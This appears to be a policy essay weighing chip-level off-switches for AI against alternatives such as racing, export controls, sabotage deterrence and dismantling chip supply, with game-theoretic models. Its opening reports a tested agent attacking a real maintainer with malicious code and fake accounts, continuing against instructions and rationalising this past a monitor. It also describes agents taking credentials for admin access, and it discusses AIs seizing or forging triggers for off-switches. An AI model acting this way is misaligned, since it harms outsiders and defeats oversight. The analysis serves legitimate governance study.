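People would need an off-switch less if AI systems reliably kept to the limits people set. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has some of the best evidence that they don't. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

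Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10, out of 43 attempts at the challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and that the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

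AISI's researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They added up to 16 pieces of information that stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. The more they added, the more often Mythos 5 said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in three out of 25 samples.

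Mythos 5 often justified its actions by reasoning, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. All the bad arguments the researchers found supported carrying on. Such reasoning could make the behaviour harder to notice, since a monitor that reads it may accept the justification. Anthropic found that its own monitor would probably have missed a similar incident for this reason.

The researchers also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Of Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 tried in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. However, the later models were also more likely to suspect an alignment test, so they may behave worse when they don't suspect one. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret too, because in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the responses it was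 getting were fabricated.

These results suggest that people need a way to stop an AI without its cooperation, but they don't show that this control has to be in the chips. AISI used its control over its own systems to contain the original incident within about an hour of discovering it. The follow-up tests covered only hacking challenges and did not examine whether a model would resist a shutdown or try to seize an off-switch.

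### The switch as a target

The keys to an off-switch would be an obvious target for an AI that wanted to stop people from interfering with it. Before and during the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents found login credentials, shared them with one another and gained administrator access to an internal service. They did this to do well on a test. A licensing service for the world's AI chips should be much better defended, but an AI with larger aims would also have much more reason to attack it.

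If chips stopped on command, an AI with a copied key could shut down its rivals' chips and keep its own running. Expiring licences would make this harder, but not impossible.

Petrie treats stealing the keys and destroying them as separate attacks, but an AI could combine them. If it copied the keys and then destroyed every other copy, everyone else's chips would stop as their licences ran out, and only the AI could start them again. A general or company executive could use a capable AI to do the same thing and then blame a rogue system.

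Petrie's threat model covers a secret project with about a billion dollars to spend and a government with physical access to the chips, but not an AI already running inside the licensing service. Software would sign the licences, and AI would probably help to write and guard that software. Splitting the keys among several holders would also protect the keys less if all the holders relied on copies of the same AI model, because if one copy was misaligned, the others probably would be too.

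An AI might be able to shut down a rival system without holding the keys to its chips. If it could forge convincing evidence that the rival had gone rogue, the keyholders might halt the chips themselves.

A halt could also take AI tools away from the people fighting the AI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected and analysed the July intrusion largely with its own AI. If somebody had stopped every licensed AI chip in response, Hugging Face could have lost those tools, while an attacker using unlicensed chips would have carried on.

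Stopping only the attacker's chips would avoid this, provided somebody knew which ones they were. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't tell Hugging Face until 20 July that the activity was probably connected to OpenAI's tests. Between those dates, an outside authority able to shut down specific chips might not have known which ones to shut down.

### Whether an alarm is real

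Even experts who study the same AI system can disagree about how dangerous it is. Cotra writes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on those tests.

The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from misaligned AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for the report.

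In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic concluded that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR reviewed this conclusion in October 2026 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

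The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. The review gives no reason to think anyone should have halted Anthropic's models in July. But its reassurance depends mostly on what the models couldn't yet do, so it will weaken as they improve. The review also offers no evidence on whether an off-switch would be safe.

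A second review shows that it can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that can automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had far more access this time, including to confidential data. A government that had promised to order a halt when a company crossed such a threshold would not have known whether to act.

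Outsiders would find it even harder to judge. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

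A government that wanted to halt a rival's chips could therefore choose the most alarming interpretation of real evidence, without having to invent a rogue AI. It could then say that it had to keep the details secret, and after an AI disaster few politicians would want to challenge it. A company that wanted to keep going could choose the mildest interpretation and withhold the rest.

If companies published more of this evidence, as Plan A would require for their research, outsiders could test both claims. Independent evaluators with access to the evidence that stays secret could also help, especially if they answered to more than one government. But careful evaluation takes time. METR published its second verdict on models from mid-July 16 weeks later, on 5 November. An emergency review could be much quicker, but evaluators would have less time to find mistakes.

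### What protection costs in speed

Most ways of protecting the off-switch from an AI, or from a government with a pretext, would make a justified halt slower or narrower.

| Design | Danger it reduces | Effect on a justified halt |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that expire within hours | A rogue AI keeps running after people notice it | Makes it faster, but a network fault or lost key would also stop harmless chips sooner |
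| Several parties must agree to a halt | Somebody steals one key or acts on a pretext | Delays it while they examine the evidence |
| Offline keys, with licences delivered by hand | An AI attacks the signing system over the internet | Could delay it by weeks, since licences would have to last between deliveries |
| Different keys for different batches of chips | One theft or deletion affects every chip | Causes little delay, but gives holders more keys to guard |
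| A baseline of work that chips can always do | A halt disables hospitals and cyber defenders | Causes no delay for other work, but can't stop an approved model that turns out to be misaligned |
| One shared signature for all chips | An AI or government halts others and spares its own licensed chips | Probably delays it, because nobody would stop everything on weak evidence |

Petrie suggests delivering licences on physical storage devices only in an emergency, when the network fails. Doing this routinely would keep the keys off the internet, but would leave a rogue AI running until its last licence expired.

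The acceptable delay depends on how fast a takeover would happen. If an AI needed months to gather power, governments could spend three days checking the evidence and still act in time. If the decisive stage took less than a day, as Forethought's figures for an AI-driven surge in research in 2040 suggest, three days would be too long. People who fear a very fast takeover therefore tend to favor an almost automatic switch, but that is also the kind an AI could most easily trigger with false evidence. Stopping dangerous research earlier, while there is still time to deliberate, would reduce the need for such a switch.

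Separating the decision to stop the chips from the decision to restart them would ease part of this conflict. Staff at a data centre could cut the power within minutes, though only at their own site. Chips in Petrie's design need a new licence whenever they restart, so the keyholders could keep them off by withholding licences, and could take longer over that decision.

Relying on the data centre's owner to cut the power would not help if the owner wanted the AI to keep running, or if the AI controlled the building's power supply. Under an agreement like Plan A, foreign inspectors at the site could have the authority to cut the power themselves, though that would be another authority they could abuse. A cautious owner might also hesitate to cut the power over a possible false alarm if a rival government could then refuse to let the chips restart.

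## How chip-level controls compare with the alternatives

If governments decided that an off-switch was too dangerous to build, they could let companies and countries race to develop AI, rely on lighter rules, threaten to sabotage each other's projects, or get rid of AI chips altogether. Each choice would still leave somebody with power over the technology.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute rates four possible futures. Bad lock-in, such as a permanent dictatorship, is the risk closest to power concentration.

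| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An international off-switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| A US national project to win the race | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, roughly as today | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The institute doesn't expect light regulation to last. It thinks governments will step in once AI matters to their armies and economies, and that could lead to the national project, which has the worst lock-in rating of the four.

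### A race won by one firm or state

One reason to leave the AI race alone is that nobody may be able to win it outright. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* expects other companies to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos models soon, because new AI abilities have always spread quickly. Some analysts also think spies would soon erase any country's lead. But the same paper points out that as hacking ability spreads, fewer people are needed to disrupt a country at a critical moment. Fast copying might therefore stop one company from dominating the market while making it easier for a small group to seize a government.

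Others want the United States to win the AI race. A single American project could apply safeguards in one place and keep dangerous models away from terrorists. It might also stop an autocratic government from using AI to dominate the world. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) treats this last aim as essential. The main difficulty is that whoever controls the project could abuse that power within the United States.

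Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe three ways that AI could help a very small group take over, even in an established democracy:

- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them.
- Developers could hide loyalties in systems that other people use. A military robot might pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade the public and hack their opponents.

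The most likely plotters, in their view, are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officers. A president who controlled an off-switch for AI chips could use it to stop opponents from using AI. Chip-level controls are therefore a poor defence against a coup unless someone outside the plot also has a say in their use.

*Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how AI could weaken civilian control of armed forces, judges that consolidation is probably more plausible than a coup. People already in office would increase their power, and AI agents would not need to band together independently. Governments have traditionally guarded against coups by dividing armed power among several forces. According to the study, dividing computing power would work only if no single coalition could disable every means of recovery. A government with three backup systems would fail that test if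 all three ran on chips that needed a licence from the same office.

The US government might gain similar power without chip-level controls. Hastings-Woodhouse explains that the Defense Production Act lets a president direct the supply of materials and services and make companies accept defence contracts. The government could buy so much compute that nobody else could train a leading model, without nationalising any company. Lawyers dispute whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. If it did, a president could control most American AI development through contracts, but would not gain control of chips in other countries.

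Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but proposes safeguards for it. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject new training runs. Technical staff could call an emergency pause and report concerns through protected channels. The project would also plan how to respond if its own people tried to seize power. These safeguards seem worth having, but a board inside the project would have to provide the check that competitors now place on any AI company. How well it did so would depend heavily on who could dismiss its members.

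A government-led race also gives leaders an excuse for secrecy. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the AI Futures Project, Marsh argues that they could claim they needed exclusive access to the best models and that openness would slow the country down. Marsh thinks an international deal would at least halve the risk of a takeover, by AI or by people, compared with a government-led race. A race among companies would be worse still, in Marsh's view, mainly because one of them would probably rush to build a misaligned superintelligence. The post doesn't derive these estimates, so they are evidence of little beyond what some supporters believe.

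The market is already concentrated. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model use that businesses build into their own software, according to a 2025 figure in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). Customers can still switch between the three, so a lead in sales does not by itself give a company lasting power. But this concentration means that a plot inside one company could reach a large part of the economy.

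An all-out race is not inevitable without chip-level controls. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to make its own AI safer, cooperate where it can and avoid provoking the race it fears. If they are right, the risk without controls depends partly on what Washington does. Supporters of chip-level controls exaggerate the benefit if they compare the controls only with a worst-case race.

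### Lighter rules

Export controls, customer checks and liability put no lock in the hardware, so a government can drop them without needing anyone's key to unlock the chips. In 2025, the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then lifted the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied President Trump (Phenomenal World, 2025). A government can drop a mistaken or abusive export rule just as quickly, but a lock built into millions of chips lasts as long as the chips do.

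The same story shows the weakness of lighter rules. If one chief executive can talk a president out of a ban, the ban won't restrain the company for long. Barnett cites a count that found one in four federal lobbyists now work on AI. He also notes that in March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

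Export controls also give the exporting country power over other countries. The Biden administration's plan for AI chips divided the world into three tiers, which *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares to first class, coach and no ticket. Close allies could buy almost freely, while countries in the middle tier faced strict caps unless their companies cut ties with China and met demanding standards. The Trump administration scrapped the plan. But according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), US policy assumes, among other things, that Washington can make other countries dependent on American AI and set conditions on their access to compute. An off-switch would also let Washington stop chips that those countries had already bought.

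Supporters of a US-China deal disagree about whether export controls help. Marsh says a larger American lead would leave more time for safety work and give China a reason to negotiate. But that lead might also convince Washington it could win without a deal. Which effect is stronger depends on which government is more reluctant to sign.

Customer checks and liability are less useful against the people most likely to concentrate power. A cloud company can check who rents its chips, but Google doesn't need to rent chips from anyone. Liability makes a company pay for harm after a court has heard the case. That should discourage carelessness, but a group that had taken over the government could also control the court.

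Davidson and colleagues suggest measures aimed more directly at coups. AI companies would write and enforce rules against misuse, let auditors look for hidden loyalties, and give several outside groups access to their best systems. Governments would watch those companies more closely and buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. These measures don't require new chips, but they would do little about a foreign rival, because American auditors can't inspect a Chinese company without China's consent.

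Marsh proposes a chip registry that would prepare for such an agreement. The US government would record where large numbers of AI chips are and who owns them. It would use satellites and other intelligence abroad, and its legal powers to demand information at home. A registry can't shut chips off, but it would help inspectors later. Marsh also wants public money for equipment that would limit a data centre to running approved models, so that it could keep operating under a deal. A few thousand trained people would install and audit the equipment. Whoever wrote the list of approved models would have considerable power, so this otherwise light measure would begin to raise the same problems as an off-switch.

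### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now at Meta, described an arrangement they called mutual assured AI malfunction. A state that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would wreck the rival's project. It might begin with secret sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Neither side would try to dominate, because each would expect the other to respond this way.

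Deterrence is attractive because it needs no treaty, inspectors or special chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that under deterrence each side slows the other down, whereas in a race each speeds up to stay ahead.

If the threat of sabotage worked, power would stay divided among the countries able to carry out an attack. Brazil and Kenya could not derail a superpower's AI project, so they would have no more say than under Plan A and no promised share of the benefits. The ability to sabotage is also a crude off-switch. No court reviews its use, and a government could threaten to use it over a trade dispute. But the target can defend against sabotage, unlike the loss of an operating licence.

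That defence is also the main difficulty. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* explains that AI companies would need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see their progress and interfere. Companies have strong reasons to improve their security. If they become very hard to hack or sabotage, rival states could stop them only with missiles, a situation Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call dangerously unstable.

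The threat of a missile strike may not be believable either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They accept that a government might take the risk if it could see an AI-driven surge in research under way, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but by then there might be little time left to act.

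A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) helps explain why nuclear deterrence is a poor guide. In the nuclear version, a state attacks first only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − *π*) × *D*) / *π*,

where *I* is the upfront cost, *D* is the damage from a nuclear war and *π* is the chance that the attack destroys the enemy's weapons before they can launch. Suppose the upfront cost is 1 and the damage is 100. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, the prize must be worth more than 102. With a 10% chance, it must be worth more than 910. The enemy's ability to strike back is what keeps the peace.

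In the model's AI race, nobody can strike back. A player who waits doesn't make a catastrophe less likely, because the other player may go ahead anyway. So the size of the prize needed to tempt a player into going first no longer depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. On this account, frightening leaders about AI won't stop them racing unless they can also stop each other.

Sabotage is one attempt to supply that, and Plan A's mutually assured compute destruction is another, which Zvi describes as a version of the same idea. Plan A differs in that the two countries would agree beforehand on how each could disable the other's chips, which should make a halt less likely to start a war than a surprise attack would. Someone who rejects the off-switch but supports deterrence by sabotage still accepts that rivals will be able to shut down each other's AI, with less warning and more physical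 destruction.

### Dismantling the chip supply chain

David Krueger, an AI researcher, proposes removing AI chips and the factories that make them. His April 2026 essay *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* presents this as a third option, in response to a documentary that offered a choice between governments spying on everybody and terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

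Not making the chips is the most direct answer to the fear of a master switch, because there would be no chips for anyone to control. Inspectors also wouldn't need to read anyone's conversations with AI. Krueger thinks this approach is practical because the supply chain depends on few places. Besides TSMC and ASML, it relies on lenses from the German company Zeiss and on one mining district in North Carolina for most of its high-quality silicon. Consumers would lose AI, but Krueger thinks they would hardly notice any other difference, because phones and laptops haven't improved much recently.

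Governments would sign an agreement and check each other's compliance. They would compensate the companies and pay generously for any unregistered chips handed in. They might also watch former industry workers to make sure they didn't start again in secret. Krueger says this would be nothing like mass surveillance. It would still cover a lot of people, since TSMC alone employs tens of thousands.

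Krueger sees the United States as the main obstacle because it leads in AI and is racing hardest. It would have to give up one of its most valuable industries, and it becomes harder to persuade as that industry grows. Delay also leaves more chips to find, and better models make each hidden chip more dangerous. Krueger fears that governments that wait will end up with either creeping surveillance or a panicked response to a disaster, including air strikes on data centres.

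Hidden chips would also matter more after a complete dismantling than under Plan A. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, cites a median estimate that a competent secret Chinese project could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute, which at the end of 2025 would have been about 100,000 H100s. Lawful projects under Plan A would have about 200 times as much, but after a complete dismantling the same hidden chips would put one country far ahead of the rest of the world, which would have none.

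The AI Futures Project rejects a full shutdown, Plan S in its terminology, mostly because it expects the agreement to be unstable and hard to sell. The same essay cites a colleague's estimate that any international slowdown has about a 50% chance of collapsing or badly degrading within ten years. Its author gives the following odds of a great future:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
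| Ten years of Plan A, carried out well | 95% |
| Ten years of strict compute caps, with no exception for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The 95% figure assumes that governments carry out the plan well for a full decade. If half the deals fail, and a failed deal is no better than no slowdown, the odds for Plan A fall to about 58%. The same adjustment lowers the odds for the compute caps to 35%. Plan A still has better odds on the author's numbers, but its lead is much smaller than in the table.

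Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagrees about what the extra time would achieve. Zvi quotes him as doubting that people working with AI to make it safe will find the right answers, or will listen if the answer is to stop. He would prefer a shutdown, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to order one. The choice between the two plans therefore depends heavily on whether AI can be trusted to help make its successors safe, which has little to do with who controls the chips.

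A shutdown would also have to end, unless people gave up advanced AI for good. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes one possibility, in which a single global project develops AI while everyone else remains under the restrictions. That project could become powerful relative to any one of the countries that created it. Dismantling the chips would then have postponed the question of who controls AI, and one organisation might eventually control it.

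### If a chip agreement collapses

Chip-level controls could leave the world worse off than no agreement if they allowed a huge build-up of compute and then failed. Forethought compares companies that keep adding compute under Plan A to people who stop a fire at their city's gates, then fill the city with dry wooden structures to study the fire.

By Forethought's figures, an AI-driven surge in research that would last a year in 2030 would take about 14 hours in 2040. This assumes that each tenfold increase in compute makes a surge five times faster. With Larsen's range of 3.5 to eight times, the same surge would take between about two hours and two and a half days.

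Published algorithms that regulators had banned as too dangerous would accumulate along with compute. A country that broke the agreement could start using all of those algorithms at once.

Spreading power among more firms makes it harder for any of them to dominate while the agreement lasts, but it also makes it more likely that one will break the agreement. The AI Futures Project counts it as a success that about ten firms would be close to the front by 2035, but each might be able to start a surge. If each firm had an independent 2% chance of trying in a given year, the chance that at least one tried would be about 4% with two firms and about 18% with ten.

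A secret AI project could concentrate power very quickly. Forethought fears that such a project could reach superintelligence within a week and gain a decisive lead, and that fear of this would tempt others to go first. It also worries that Plan A would help China win a later race, because China would have caught up in algorithms and nearly caught up in compute, and already has the stronger industry. Forethought thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator. Even so, it expects Plan A to reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much more than the plan raises the chance of that outcome.

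The objection matters less the more dangerous the race would have been anyway. If a surge already had a 99% chance of killing everyone, making it 100 times faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented a surge, and the risk of extinction was 10%, the agreement would have supplied the compute needed for a disaster.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes much of this, accepting that the build-up could easily leave the world in more danger than no slowdown at all, unless governments prepare to remove the chips if the deal fails. It argues that AI has to improve somewhat during the agreement so that it can help with safety research, and that adding compute is a safer way to improve it than developing better algorithms, because guards can watch a data centre but algorithms leak to secret projects.

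Extra compute can also make up for any efficiency lost by using safer methods. Today's models do much of their reasoning in words that people can read. A model that reasoned in its own internal code might be more efficient but harder to monitor. Two governments could ban such models and use more chips to get the same ability from models that reason in readable words, which the essay calls paying a "safety tax".

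Some readers think Forethought exaggerates the speed. One commenter on its essay points out that compute can't shorten every step. An experiment that takes a week to give a result will still take a week with a million more chips. If such waits make up 5% of a one-year surge, the surge will take at least 18 days however much compute anyone adds. That would still be alarmingly fast, but inspectors would have more than two weeks to notice it, rather than half a day.

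Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments stop the growth of compute and let algorithms improve slowly. Its best argument is that this choice is easier to reverse, because a country can build more chips later but will be very reluctant to destroy valuable ones. A reader commenting on the newsletter version objects that progress in algorithms is less predictable and harder to govern, since somebody might invent a far more efficient method without warning.

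Freezing compute would preserve today's distribution of it. By Forethought's figures, the United States would have ten times as much as China for as long as the freeze lasted. A freeze would require destroying less compute than the other version of the deal, but it would leave power more concentrated and give China less reason to sign.

### What would keep the parties in

An agreement is likely to collapse once one side expects to gain from its collapse. Aarne and Petrie model the choice between keeping the agreement and cheating in the hope of winning a race. They assume that winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as keeping the agreement and an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

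Aarne and Petrie base the 10% partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They use a higher figure than the survey's because the researchers allowed for the possibility that countries would cooperate, and may have left out disasters such as a war over AI.

With these numbers, the agreement is stable as long as the first side to cheat has less than a 74% chance of winning, since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think flexHEG checks would probably catch cheating quickly enough to keep that chance well below 74%, perhaps close to 50%.

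If victory is worth 2 instead of 1.5, the limit drops from 74% to 56%, and the risk of catastrophe would have to be about 33% to bring it back up. Above a certain level of risk, cheating isn't worthwhile even for a side that is sure to win. The report gives this threshold as 1 divided by the value of winning, but the correct result from its inequality is 1 minus that figure. For a value of 1.5, the threshold is therefore 33%, not 67%, so agreements are somewhat more stable than the printed formula implies.

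In the model, a build-up of compute makes a race faster and therefore more dangerous, which should discourage cheating, but it also makes the first side to cheat more likely to win before anyone reacts. If that side's chance of winning rose to 95%, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 30% to deter it from cheating. Aarne and Petrie themselves warn that a verification-only agreement leaves both sides with a great deal of unrestricted compute, which they could turn to dangerous work as soon as the agreement failed.

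The model probably makes agreements look safer than they are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than extinction. Most governments would rather lose to people than to a rogue AI, so they would be more tempted to gamble on winning than the model implies. It also treats each state as having a single set of interests. A president who expected to rule the world personally might value victory at far more than 1.5, whatever it was worth to the country.

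### An illustrative break-even calculation

The following numbers are illustrative and are not forecasts. Let *p* be the risk of lasting power concentration without chip-level controls, and let *r* now stand for the fraction of that risk that the controls remove. As before, *c* is the chance that somebody captures the controls and gains lasting power that way, here counted only in the cases where the remaining risk doesn't come true. The controls help only if

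*c* < *pr* / (1 − *p*(1 − *r*)).

The table gives the highest chance of capture at which the controls would still be worth having.

| Risk without controls (*p*) | Controls remove a quarter of it | Controls remove half | Controls remove three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3% | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 20% | 5.9% | 11.1% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 20% | 33.3% | 42.9% |

If the controls halve the risk *p*, someone who puts *p* at 20% can accept up to an 11.1% chance of capture, while someone who puts it at 5% can accept only 2.6%. So two people could agree on how well an off-switch works and how easily a government could misuse it, and still reach opposite conclusions about whether it is worth having.

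Chip-level controls should also be compared with the best alternative, which may not be a race. If lighter rules would cut the risk from 20% to 16% with no danger of capture, and chip-level controls would cut it to 10%, the highest acceptable chance of capture falls from 11.1% to 6.7%.

If an agreement collapses, *r* falls. Suppose an agreement has an even chance of lasting, and the risk is 5% if it lasts but 25% if it collapses, because of the build-up of compute. The average risk is 15%, so the controls remove only a quarter of the original 20%. If a collapse raised the risk to 35%, the average would be 20% and the controls would remove none of the risk, even if nobody captured them.

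The two sides dispute all three inputs. Supporters such as Kokotajlo put *p* high because they expect superintelligence soon and count a takeover by misaligned AI as the most extreme concentration of power. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes, finds the premise of Plan A implausible, and someone who shares his view would put *p* much lower. Marsh's claim that a deal at least halves the risk, compared with a government-led race, implies an *r* of at least one half, while Forethought's objection is a reason to expect a lower *r*. The two sides disagree most over *c*, the chance of capture. Scott Alexander compares chip rules to the rules for Xanax, and the Draconian-measures essay compares strict controls to Russian roulette, but neither gives a number for *c*.
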